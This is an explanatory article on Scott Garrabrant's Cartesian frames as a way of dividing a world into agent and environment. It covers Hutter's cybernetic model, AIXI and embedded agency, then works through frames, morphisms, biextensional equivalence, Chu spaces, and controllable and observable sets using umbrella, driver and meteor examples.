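# Cartesian Frames and the Choice of a Boundary Between Agent and Environment

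## The agent–environment split and why it came into question

Cartesian frames are a mathematical way of describing what an agent can bring about. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety theory, set them out in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first post in a series on the AI Alignment Forum. A frame splits whatever determines how the world turns out into an agent's options and its environment's options. The same world can be split in many ways. One can treat a company as the agent and its market as the environment, or treat the sales department as the agent and the rest of the company as part of the environment. People who model agents in the usual way rarely ask which split is right, or what "right" would mean, because they draw the boundary before doing anything else.

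### Actions out, observations in

In the usual model, an agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the cybernetic agent model. His agent chooses each action using a policy, a rule based on everything exchanged so far. The environment's reply depends on the same history plus the new action. When both sides are computable, Hutter models them as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes) that share two tapes, one for actions and one for perceptions. These shared tapes are the only connection between the machines, and each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access.

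Up to this point the two sides are interchangeable, as Hutter remarks. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) likewise includes a formal remark that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Hutter breaks the symmetry by adding a reward to what the agent perceives and having the agent maximise it. He does this because humans will eventually be the environment that the agent talks to, and they want to dictate what is good, "not the other way round".

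Researchers still build on this model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) compares models that predict observations from actions, models that predict actions from observations, and models of both together. All three kinds presuppose an interface that separates actions from observations.

The location of that interface is less settled than the diagrams suggest. *2.1 Agents and Environments*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, counts the body as part of the agent, along with a controller that receives percepts from it. Sutton and Barto, whose textbook is the standard one on reinforcement learning (learning from reward), draw the boundary further in. In a passage reproduced in the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they assign a robot's motors, linkages and sensors to the environment,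 along with an animal's muscles and skeleton. They also treat the reward as external, though the body presumably computes it. Both choices are valid, since the cycle of actions and observations runs equally well with the boundary in either place.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Hutter's AIXI takes the separation as far as it will go. He first described it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI is a definition of an ideal agent and nobody can run it. It does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable one and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice of action at step $k$ as

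$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \dots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal Turing machine $U$ and represents a candidate environment that would produce the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in response to the actions $a$. A program of length $\ell(q)$ gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit halves its weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima average over the environment's possible responses and select the best action at each later step.

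AIXI is optimal only on average. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

AIXI is also uncomputable. Its hypotheses include only computable environments, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment.

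### Agents that are parts of their worlds

"Embedded Agency" calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" and argues that real agents are nothing like them. It illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, he can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and her choices are facts about that environment. Her mind is smaller than the world, so it cannot contain a complete model of the world. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and she can change her own parts, perhaps for the worse. She also has no clean input and output channels, since a large enough world may contain copies of her.

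In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes a boundary that only sensory information and motor outputs can cross. It is named after Descartes, who separated mind from matter. Yudkowsky gives two everyday examples of events that this boundary rules out. A person who eats a psychedelic mushroom changes the computations by which she thinks, and an agent that drops an anvil on its own head stops computing. Neither event can happen to an agent in the standard model, where the environment affects the agent only through its sensory input.

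The problem also affects the idea of choosing. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. A common way to value an action is to condition on it, which means asking how probable the good outcomes are given that the agent takes it. But if the agent knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability of taking the five is zero, and the value of taking it is zero divided by zero. AIXI's formula avoids this because it treats actions as inputs to the environment, with no probabilities of their own.

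Demski and Garrabrant use the case of two robots that have had the same experiences and run the same code to show why an agent's boundary matters. Whether each robot controls one action or two, they say, depends on where one draws the line around "yourself". In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) work through the best-known case, a prisoner's dilemma between two identical AI agents. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its policy as separate from the world defects, while one that models itself and its surroundings as a single "universe" takes its own choice as evidence of its twin's and cooperates. This reasoning relies on evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of having done them would be. Defenders of causal decision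 theory, which counts only what an action causes, do not accept this reasoning.

### What happens when AIXI predicts itself

An obvious fix is to remove the boundary between agent and environment from AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts what it will perceive given its actions, but does not predict the actions themselves. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied joint AIXI, a variant that applies the same simplicity-weighted prediction to the whole history, including actions. They note that people had usually assumed, without proof, that this variant fails.

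In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, the agent outputs a bit and the environment returns the same bit as the reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns this. Infinitely often, its probability that the reward will match the action just taken is below 1 by at least a fixed margin, and its probability for the entire run of matching rewards goes to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor does not have this problem, because "the environment copies the action" is one of its hypotheses and always keeps a share of the weight. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the actions. The actions come from a process more complex than any of the hypotheses, so some action sequences can make the reward predictions worse as well.

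The theorem covers a worst case in which an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence when it chooses its own actions, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open how it would behave in practice. They also show that if the predictor is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, it learns every deterministic environment. For a fuller solution they look to reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets an agent's hypotheses include machines as powerful as the agent. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device to construct agents whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents like themselves. These constructions still assume unlimited computing power, so Emmy's problem of being smaller than her world remains. The evidence supports the claim that removing the line between agent and environment loses guarantees the line provided, and that recovering them takes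 real work, but not the stronger claim that AIXI cannot be part of its world.

### Possible worlds, partitions and payoff tables

Garrabrant instead started with the world and asked how many ways one could divide it into an agent and an environment. His approach uses some older ideas from philosophy and game theory.

A possible world is one complete way that things could go, usually a whole history. A fact corresponds to the set of worlds in which it holds. The modeller decides how much detail a complete world includes. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which presents the theory to philosophers, gives an example in which one set of worlds distinguishes only whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch, and a finer set also distinguishes whether her socks are red or yellow.

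A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts that together cover all of it. For example, the four worlds that combine Amy's lunch with her socks can be partitioned into two parts by lunch or into two parts by socks. Each partition corresponds to a question, with one part for each possible answer, and here the answers to both questions identify a single world. In the neatest kind of agent–environment split, the agent determines the answer to one question, everything else determines the answer to the other, and the two answers together leave only one possible world.

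A payoff table lists one party's options as rows and the other's as columns, and each cell holds what that combination is worth. The other party may be a person or just the weather. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild describe a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway, and who likes a view but hates to be late:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

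Such a table assumes that any row can occur with any column. This is harmless for a driver and the weather, but Newcomb's problem is harder to reconcile with it. In that problem, a person may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a second box that certainly holds a smaller sum. A reliable predictor has put money in the opaque box only if it forecast that the person would leave the second box. The table has two rows (one box or two) and two columns (money in the opaque box or none), but because the predictor is reliable, two of the four cells almost never occur. One can read part of the long dispute over this problem as a dispute over whether the table divides the situation fairly.

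### What the frames were meant to replace

A Cartesian frame is roughly a table of this kind with possible worlds in its cells rather than payoffs. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects that existing models take "agent" and "environment" as basic, with a simple and stable input–output relation between them, and that they fix one way of dividing the world into variables, with no means of switching to another. He says frames are "intended to supersede" the cybernetic agent model. He keeps that model's division into two sides but treats it as a way of looking at the world that the modeller imposes, and he hopes to derive inputs, outputs and time from the table instead of assuming them.

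The slides for Garrabrant's 2020 talk *Cartesian Frames* list three "conceptual parents": Hutter's cybernetic agent model, Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and game theory. In the post, he describes the combination as applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's.

Pearl starts from a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values that some variables can take. From the dependencies among the variables, he infers a diagram of what causes what, and with it something like an order in time. Garrabrant wanted a similar derivation for agency, and he started from game theory, which can represent one game in two ways. The extensive form is a tree showing who moves when and what they know, and the normal form is a table with a row or column for each complete strategy. Converting the tree to a table is routine.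 Garrabrant wanted to do the reverse and find out how much about time and about who knew what can be recovered from the table alone, with its labels removed.

Pearl's method takes variables as given, whereas Garrabrant wanted to start with bare possible worlds and find the variables afterwards, perhaps several incompatible sets of them. He also left out much of game theory, including utilities and any theory of rational choice. A frame describes what an agent could do, and Garrabrant left the question of what the agent will or should do for later.

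### What "privileged" can mean

If modellers impose the split between agent and environment, one can still ask whether any split is privileged, meaning that facts about the world determine it regardless of the modeller's purposes. People who say that a privileged split exists, or that none does, can mean quite different things.

The boldest claim is uniqueness, meaning that exactly one split is correct. In Hutter's picture this is true by construction, because the private work tapes distinguish the two machines. Embedded agents have no such tapes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) discusses Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may belong with the person or with the things acted on.

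A more modest claim is that some splits are objectively better than others, even if several tie for best. A boundary around a bird seems better than one around its left wing and a passing cloud, but anyone who makes this claim needs to explain why that preference is more than habit. Abel and colleagues are largely sceptical. They argue that whether a thermostat, for example, counts as an agent depends on a "reference frame". Their notion of a frame is broader than Garrabrant's and includes a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding what counts as pursuing a goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary, but they also write that nobody knows which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and they mention predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. If such a principle proved defensible, some boundaries would be better than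 others. They acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical, and they don't formally define a reference frame.

Another view, invariance, is that some facts about agency hold under every split, and it does not rank the splits. Garrabrant had a similar idea in mind when he hoped to separate features of agency that are "more description-invariant" from those that depend heavily on how one divides up the world.

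*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example from reinforcement learning. Programs that learn to play video games usually shrink the screen image first, and one can count this step as part of either the environment or the agent. The optimal value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable from each state and action, generally differs between the two descriptions, though many learning algorithms behave identically under both.

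Jiang reduces this to a toy problem with one available action and two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both, and its average reward is 0.5 wherever the agent–environment boundary is drawn. If the two situations count as different states, both predictions are wrong, and a standard theorem guarantees only an average reward of at least −0.5, which is uninformative because rewards are never negative. If the boundary moves so that the situations merge into one state with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right and the same theorem guarantees 0.5. Jiang then proves a guarantee whose assumptions refer to states only through the predictions the learner can make, and it gives 0.5 for either boundary.

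So one can accept invariance and reject the other two claims, just as one can hold that a table is twice as long as it is wide without thinking that metres are the correct unit. One can also think that one split is correct but that nothing interesting about agency stays the same when the split changes, in which case finding the correct split would matter a great deal.

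## What a Cartesian frame is, and when two frames are the same

A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds, called the world set, is a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is a set of agent options, $E$ is a set of environment options, and the dot is a function that takes one option from each set and returns a world in $W$. So $a \cdot e$ is the world that results from agent option $a$ and environment option $e$.

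A small frame is easiest to read as a matrix, with agent options as rows, environment options as columns and worlds as entries. Suppose someone decides whether to carry an umbrella on a day that may be wet or dry, and that $W$ has four worlds, $ur$, $us$, $nr$ and $ns$ (umbrella and rain, umbrella and sun, and so on):

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | $ur$ | $us$ |
| No umbrella | $nr$ | $ns$ |

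In this table, the agent settles one question, the environment settles another, and each pair of answers gives a different world. The definition requires only that every cell hold exactly one world, so the same world may fill several cells, and some worlds in $W$ may not appear at all. If the worlds in $W$ differed only in whether the person gets wet, three of the four cells would hold the same world, "dry". The worlds that appear in the table make up the frame's image.

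Garrabrant and colleagues call the object a frame because it is one way of dividing up the world, and Cartesian because it keeps the agent formally separate from the environment and lets the agent choose freely. They link this freedom to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's account of an act as a proposition the agent can make true if he pleases. In the matrix, freedom means that any row can be paired with any column.

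### What the rows and columns stand for

The rows of a frame are the elements of $A$, which Garrabrant describes as ways the agent can choose to be. He avoids the word "outputs", which would fit the actions that Hutter's agent writes on a tape. An output needs a channel, and somebody then has to decide where the channel ends, for instance whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words. A row needs no channel, and its only mathematical content is the list of worlds it leads to, one for each column.

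A frame represents observation with extra rows, so it needs no separate input channel. If the person in the example looks out of the window first, she has four options: carry the umbrella, leave it, carry it only if it rains, or carry it only if the sun shines. The four-row frame gives no reason to treat the first two as basic and the other two as conditional policies built from them, though most people would. One could equally treat the last two as basic, and then "always carry it" would be the policy that depends on the weather.

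The table also leaves out time. A row may be a single movement or a plan for a whole year, a world may be a moment or a complete history, and the table doesn't show which side moved first. The columns carry no probabilities, and one can read them as things the environment might do or as the agent's uncertainty about its situation. The entries are worlds, and the table does not rank them by utility. Garrabrant and colleagues sometimes put numbers in the cells, as in the driver's table, but there each number is treated as a world and stands for any outcome the driver likes that much. The definition allows either set of options to be infinite or empty.

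Garrabrant also suggests reading a column as one possible function from the agent's behaviour to the world. This reading matters in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor never errs, two cells of the usual table hold worlds that cannot occur, but the definition requires every cell to be filled. Another frame over the same four worlds has a single column, "the predictor forecasts correctly", in which taking one box leads to the world where the opaque box is full and taking both leads to the world where it is empty. Taking both boxes is better in every column of the first frame, but taking one is better in the second. Both frames satisfy the definition, so choosing between them requires an argument from outside it.

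### Swapping the two sides

Every frame $C$ has a dual, $C^* = (E, A, \star)$ with $e \star a = a \cdot e$, which exchanges the agent and the environment. Taking the dual transposes the matrix. In the dual of the umbrella frame, the weather is the agent, with the options rain and sun, and the person with the umbrella is part of its environment. Taking the dual twice gives back the original frame.

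Hutter noticed a similar symmetry in his own model and broke it by giving one side a reward. A frame contains no reward, so the symmetry is complete, and nothing in the matrix marks the rows as the side that deserves the name "agent". (Whether something outside the matrix could do so is a separate question.)

The swap is odd under some interpretations. The agent's options are possible in the sense that the agent could choose them, but the environment's may be possible only in the sense that the agent doesn't know which is actual. If the columns represent uncertainty, the dual turns the "could" in "I could carry an umbrella" into the "could" in "it could rain". Both kinds of possibility have the same mathematics, so telling them apart requires an interpretation.

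### Comparing frames

Since many frames fit on one world set, one needs a way to relate them. A morphism is a pair of maps from one frame to another. Let $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ and $D = (B, F, \star)$ be frames over the same $W$. A morphism from $C$ to $D$ consists of a function $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and a function $h$ from $F$ to $E$ such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F.$$

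This equation is the adjointness condition. The agent map $g$ runs forwards, from $C$'s options to $D$'s, and the environment map $h$ runs backwards, because a morphism pairs the agent of $C$ with the environment of $D$. The agent picks $a$ from its options in $C$, and the environment picks $f$ from its options in $D$. One can find the resulting world by translating $a$ with $g$ and looking up the cell in $D$'s table, or by translating $f$ with $h$ and looking up the cell in $C$'s table. The condition requires both lookups to give the same world.

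Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the driver. She then discovers a third road through the countryside, which is as fast as the highway, has a nice view and is unaffected by the weather:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Countryside road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let $C$ be the old frame with two roads and $D$ the new one with three. Let $g$ send each old road to itself and $h$ send each kind of weather to itself. The first route then uses the new table and the second uses the old one. For the seaside road, both routes give 1 in the rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in the sun. For the highway, both give 5 in all three kinds of weather. All six equations hold, so $(g, h)$ is a morphism. The countryside row isn't used, because $g$ sends no road to it.

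There is no morphism in the other direction. It would have to send the countryside road to one of the old roads, and the value 6 would then have to appear in the old table, which it doesn't.

There is a second, less obvious morphism from $C$ to $D$, in which $g$ sends both old roads to the highway and $h$ sends every kind of weather to cloud. Under cloud both old roads are worth 5, and the highway is always worth 5, so the condition holds. This works only because all outcomes worth 5 count as one world in the table. If every combination of road and weather were its own world, $g$ and $h$ would have to map every label to itself to satisfy the equation, and only the first morphism would remain. Which morphisms exist therefore depends on how finely $W$ distinguishes outcomes.

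In his slides, Garrabrant interprets a morphism from $C$ to $D$ both as the interface just described and as a sign that $D$'s agent is at least as strong as $C$'s. The second reading follows from the first in at least one respect, since if $C$'s agent can guarantee a set of worlds by choosing $a$, $D$'s agent can guarantee the same set by choosing $g(a)$.

"Stronger" covers two different advantages. The driver with three roads has an extra option. A driver with the two old roads and a promise that it will not rain has an environment that can do less. A morphism runs from the old frame to each of these frames. If every combination of road and weather is its own world, there is no morphism in either direction between the two improved frames, because the three-road driver can reach worlds on the countryside road that the other driver cannot, and the other driver never has to deal with rain.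 Morphisms therefore leave many pairs of frames unranked.

Morphisms also compose. To combine a morphism from $C$ to $D$ with one from $D$ to a third frame, we chain the agent maps forwards and the environment maps backwards, which gives a morphism from $C$ to the third frame. Taking duals reverses every morphism. For example, the new road makes the driver stronger, so in the dual frames, where the weather is the agent, it makes the weather weaker.

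### When two frames count as the same

Apart from plain identity, the strictest kind of sameness is isomorphism. Two frames are isomorphic if there is a morphism between them in which both maps are one-to-one and onto. This means that one can turn either frame's matrix into the other's by relabelling and reordering rows and columns. Labels such as "seaside road" therefore don't affect whether two frames are isomorphic.

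Garrabrant and colleagues argue that this is still too strict. If two acts lead to the same outcome whatever the environment does, they are effectively the same act, and listing both gives the agent no new choice. Likewise, duplicate columns give the environment no new choice. A frame without duplicate rows or columns is called biextensional. Merging duplicates turns any frame into a biextensional one, called its biextensional collapse. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are isomorphic.

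Here are two frames over four worlds, which one can reduce by hand:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} w_0 & w_1 & w_1 \\ w_2 & w_3 & w_3 \\ w_0 & w_1 & w_1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} w_2 & w_3 & w_2 \\ w_0 & w_1 & w_0 \\ w_2 & w_3 & w_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In $M$ the third row repeats the first, so delete it. The third column now repeats the second, so delete that too. In $N$ the third row and the third column both repeat the first. This leaves

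$$\hat{M} = \begin{pmatrix} w_0 & w_1 \\ w_2 & w_3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{N} = \begin{pmatrix} w_2 & w_3 \\ w_0 & w_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and swapping the rows of $\hat{N}$ gives $\hat{M}$. So $M$ and $N$ are biextensionally equivalent. They are not isomorphic, since $w_1$ appears four times in $M$ and only once in $N$, and relabelling cannot change that. It makes no difference whether one deletes rows or columns first.

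One might have expected a simpler test, that two frames are the same if there is a morphism each way. This fails. Take a frame in which the outcome is $w_0$ unless both sides cooperate to produce $w_1$, and a second frame with one row, one column and the single world $w_0$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_0 & w_0 \\ w_0 & w_1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} w_0 \end{pmatrix}$$

There is a morphism from the large frame to the small one, which amounts to restricting the environment to its first column. There is also a morphism back, which amounts to the agent committing to its first row. The frames are still not equivalent, because they differ in size and neither matrix has duplicate rows or columns. Equivalence also requires that going from either frame to the other and back takes each row to one with the same worlds in every column, and likewise for columns. Here the round trip from the large frame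 sends the second row to the first, which loses the world $w_1$.

Whether two options are duplicates depends on what the worlds include. Garrabrant imagines an agent that chooses whether to think about green or red and whether to go for a walk or stay at home, in an environment that is either safe or has bears. If the worlds include the agent's thoughts, its four options give four different rows. If they do not, the two walking rows are identical, as are the two staying rows, and the frame collapses to two rows. Likewise, two ways of doing a job that differ only in effort count as one option unless the worlds include the effort.

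For Garrabrant, the point of the equivalence is that it lets one be less of a realist about options and focus on differences between worlds. This can still account for the agent's inner life, because anything about the agent that matters can be included in the worlds. The drawback is that a dispute about whether an agent really has two options or one becomes a dispute about how much detail belongs in $W$.

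### The two extremes

Over any world set there is a frame in which the environment settles everything, and another in which the agent does. For the four umbrella worlds they are

$$1 = \begin{pmatrix} ur & us & nr & ns \end{pmatrix} \qquad \bot = \begin{pmatrix} ur \\ us \\ nr \\ ns \end{pmatrix}$$

The frame $1$ has one agent option and a column for every world, so the agent is a bystander who cannot affect which world occurs. The frame $\bot$ has one column and a row for every world, so the agent picks the world it wants. In the umbrella case, we can think of this agent as the person and the weather together. Each frame is the dual of the other.

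The frames $1$ and $\bot$ have restricted versions for any set $S$ of worlds. In $1_S$ the agent is a bystander who is guaranteed that the world will lie in $S$, and in $\bot_S$ the agent can choose any world in $S$ but no others. Up to equivalence, these are the only frames with one row or one column. If an agent has exactly one option, its frame is determined, up to equivalence, by which worlds may occur. For example, if the seaside road closes and the driver has only the highway, her frame is a row of three fives, which collapses to a single cell.

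Every other frame with at least one row and one column lies between the extremes in the ordering by morphisms. Any row $a$ of such a frame gives a morphism from $1$ to the frame, which sends each environment option $e$ to the world $a \cdot e$. Any column $e$ gives a morphism from the frame to $\bot$, which sends each agent option $a$ to the world $a \cdot e$. The adjointness condition holds automatically in both cases. So any such agent is at least as strong as the bystander and at most as strong as the agent that picks the world, though two agents in between may not be comparable. The remaining frames have no rows or no columns, so their image is empty, and there are three of them up to equivalence.

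### Chu spaces

None of this mathematics was new in 2020. Garrabrant and colleagues state that Cartesian frames "are exactly Chu spaces", which are named after Po-Hsiang Chu, a student of the mathematician Michael Barr. Chu worked out the details of Barr's idea in a master's thesis, which became an appendix to a book that Barr published in 1979. A Chu space over a set $K$ consists of a set of points, a set of states, and a function that assigns an element of $K$ to each pair of a point and a state. A Cartesian frame is a Chu space over $W$ whose points are the agent's options and whose states are the environment's options. The morphisms are also the same.

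Mathematicians had different objects in mind, such as topological spaces. A topological space is a set of points together with a collection of "open" sets, which describe which points lie near one another. Its matrix has a row for each point and a column for each open set, with a 1 where the point belongs to the set and a 0 where it does not. A morphism between two such matrices is a continuous function, which sends points of the first space to points of the second. The backward map, which looks strange in the driver example, is an ordinary part of topology. It sends each open set of the second space to the set of points that land in it, which continuity requires to be open too. The adjointness condition is that a point lies in this set exactly when its image lies in the original open set.

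Because of this ancestry, Garrabrant could use a lot of existing mathematics. For each world set, the frames and their morphisms form a category, a collection of objects linked by maps that compose. Mathematicians had already studied this category and connected it with linear logic, a logic in which reasoning from a premise uses it up. Linear logic has several versions of "and" and "or", and Garrabrant borrowed their symbols for ways of combining agents.

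Reading the rows as an agent's options raises two questions that someone studying topological spaces as Chu spaces has little reason to ask. The first is which sets of entries a single row can guarantee, and the answer describes what the agent can control. The second is whether one row can copy a second row in some worlds and a third row in others, and the answer describes what the agent can observe. The person using the matrix has to supply this interpretation, because a topological space's matrix satisfies the same definition as the driver's, even though points in a space don't make choices.

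## What the agent can control and observe within a frame

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes what an agent can control and what it can observe as collections of sets of worlds, which replace the outputs and inputs of Hutter's model. Each set represents a fact, such as the fact that woolly mammoths exist, and an agent that controls that set controls whether mammoths exist. The facts an agent can force to be true may be about its own muscles or about something a mile away.

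### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Take a frame $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ over $W$ and a set $S$ of worlds. The agent can ensure $S$ if some row of the matrix lies entirely inside $S$. It can prevent $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$, and it controls $S$ if it can do both:

$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

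$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C) = \mathrm{Ensure}(C) \cap \mathrm{Prevent}(C)$$

The order of "some row" and "every column" matters, because the same row has to work for every column. In the umbrella frame with two rows, consider the set $\{ur, ns\}$, in which the person carries an umbrella exactly when it rains. For each kind of weather, one of her two rows lands in this set, but neither row does so for both, so she cannot ensure it.

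An agent that can ensure a fact can also ensure anything that follows from it. If it can ensure that mammoths exist, it can ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist. But an agent that controls a fact may not control combinations of that fact with others. The person with the umbrella controls whether she carries it, but she doesn't control whether she carries it in the rain, since she cannot make it rain. She also doesn't control whether "she carries it or it rains" is true, since rain makes that true even if she leaves the umbrella at home.

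What an agent can control and observe depends on the frame. In the dual of the umbrella frame, where the weather is the agent, the weather controls whether it rains. If the agent can ensure $S$, the environment cannot prevent it, because otherwise the agent's row and the environment's column would meet in a cell whose world is both inside and outside $S$. But sometimes the agent cannot ensure a set and the environment cannot prevent it either. For example, the person cannot ensure that her umbrella matches the weather, and the weather cannot prevent it.

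### The test for observation

Garrabrant's definition of observation does not mention senses or signals. An agent can observe whether $S$ holds if it can make its choice depend on $S$, and it must be able to do this for every pair of its options. Precisely, $S$ is observable in $C$ if for every $a_0$ and $a_1$ in $A$ there is an $a$ in $A$ such that, for every $e$ in $E$,

$$a \cdot e \in S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \cdot e \notin S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e.$$

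The option $a$ carries out the conditional policy "if $S$, do $a_0$, and if not, do $a_1$". In each environment, $a$ must produce the same world as $a_0$ if the world $a$ produces is in $S$, and the same world as $a_1$ if it is not. The main theorem about observation depends on testing the world that $a$ itself produces.

An agent can always observe the whole set $W$ and the empty set, because the policy "if $W$, do $a_0$" is just $a_0$. If an agent can observe $S$, it can observe the complement of $S$, since swapping $a_0$ and $a_1$ gives the required policy. If it can observe both $S$ and $T$, it can also observe whether at least one of them holds. Because it can observe $S$, it has an option $b$ that does $a_0$ in $S$ and $a_1$ elsewhere. Because it can observe $T$, it has an option that does $a_0$ in $T$ and $b$ elsewhere, which amounts to doing $a_0$ when $S$ or $T$ holds and $a_1$ otherwise.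 So anything an agent could work out by "and", "or" and "not" from things it observes also counts as observed. Unlike most models of agents, this definition does not separate sensory data from what the agent infers from them.

Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if they become isomorphic once duplicate rows and columns are merged. Garrabrant (2020) proves in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that such frames have the same ensurable, controllable and observable sets.

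### The umbrella, without and with a look out of the window

The world set $W = \{ur, us, nr, ns\}$ has sixteen subsets, few enough to check them all. The person who decides without knowing the weather has a frame with two rows. She can ensure seven sets: the two rows $\{ur, us\}$ and $\{nr, ns\}$, the four sets of three worlds (each of which contains one of those rows), and $W$. She can prevent the complements of these seven. Only $\{ur, us\}$ and $\{nr, ns\}$ are on both lists, so these are her controllable sets. They correspond to carrying the umbrella and not carrying it.

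She can observe only the empty set and $W$. She cannot observe rain, which is the set $\{ur, nr\}$, because her frame has no row for the policy "carry the umbrella if it rains, and leave it if not". That row would have $ur$ under rain and $ns$ under sun.

Now let her look out of the window before she decides. This adds two rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | $ur$ | $us$ |
| No umbrella | $nr$ | $ns$ |
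| Umbrella only if it rains | $ur$ | $ns$ |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | $nr$ | $us$ |

She can now ensure each of the four rows, and the complement of each row is another row, so she controls the four sets $\{ur, us\}$, $\{nr, ns\}$, $\{ur, ns\}$ and $\{nr, us\}$. The last two let her guarantee that the umbrella matches the weather, or that it doesn't, neither of which she could do before.

Her observable sets are the empty set, $\{ur, nr\}$, $\{us, ns\}$ and $W$, so she can observe whether it rains. She can do this because the four rows contain every combination of the two possible entries under rain and the two under sun. For any pair of rows, some row has the rain entry of the first and the sun entry of the second.

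Garrabrant also proves a general version of this. Whenever an agent can observe $S$, it can be split into two agents. One is promised that the world will be in $S$ and chooses what to do there, and the other is promised that the world will not be in $S$ and chooses what to do in that case. Here each of the two chooses between umbrella and no umbrella, which gives the four rows.

### Why no two of the four options are basic

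Nothing in the frame makes taking the umbrella and leaving it basic options, with the other two rows as policies built from them. Swapping the worlds $us$ and $ns$ throughout the table turns the "umbrella" row into the "umbrella only if it rains" row and vice versa, and the other two rows also change places. Apart from the order of the rows, the table stays the same. So anything one can say about "umbrella" and "no umbrella" from the pattern of the table alone also applies to the two weather-dependent rows. Garrabrant says that part of the point of the framework is to privilege neither pair.

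Someone who thinks that carrying the umbrella is the basic act can point out that the person holds an umbrella in both $ur$ and $us$, but not in $ns$. A frame treats its worlds as bare elements of a set, so this similarity has to come from outside the frame. Whether such similarities are objective is part of the larger dispute about privileged splits.

### The meteor

Garrabrant's third example adds an environment option in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born. Nobody is there to carry an umbrella, so there is one new world, $m$, and it fills the whole new column:

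| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | $ur$ | $us$ | $m$ |
| No umbrella | $nr$ | $ns$ | $m$ |
| Umbrella only if it rains | $ur$ | $ns$ | $m$ |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | $nr$ | $us$ | $m$ |

The agent now controls nothing. Every row contains $m$, so any set the agent can ensure includes $m$, and any set it can prevent excludes $m$. No set meets both conditions. The same argument applies to any frame with a column that contains only one world. An agent therefore has no controllable sets if its choice makes no difference in even one possible environment, however unlikely.

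The agent can still ensure $\{ur, us, m\}$, though, so it can guarantee that it carries an umbrella if no meteor strikes. In general, if it could ensure a set before, it can now ensure that set with $m$ added, and there are nine such sets. Garrabrant considers treating ensurable sets as the agent's "outputs", which would avoid the odd result, and he says in a comment on the later post that early versions of the theory had only ensurables. He prefers controllables because they have other convenient properties, and because an operation on frames lets one assume that no meteor strikes, after which the agent has controllable sets again.

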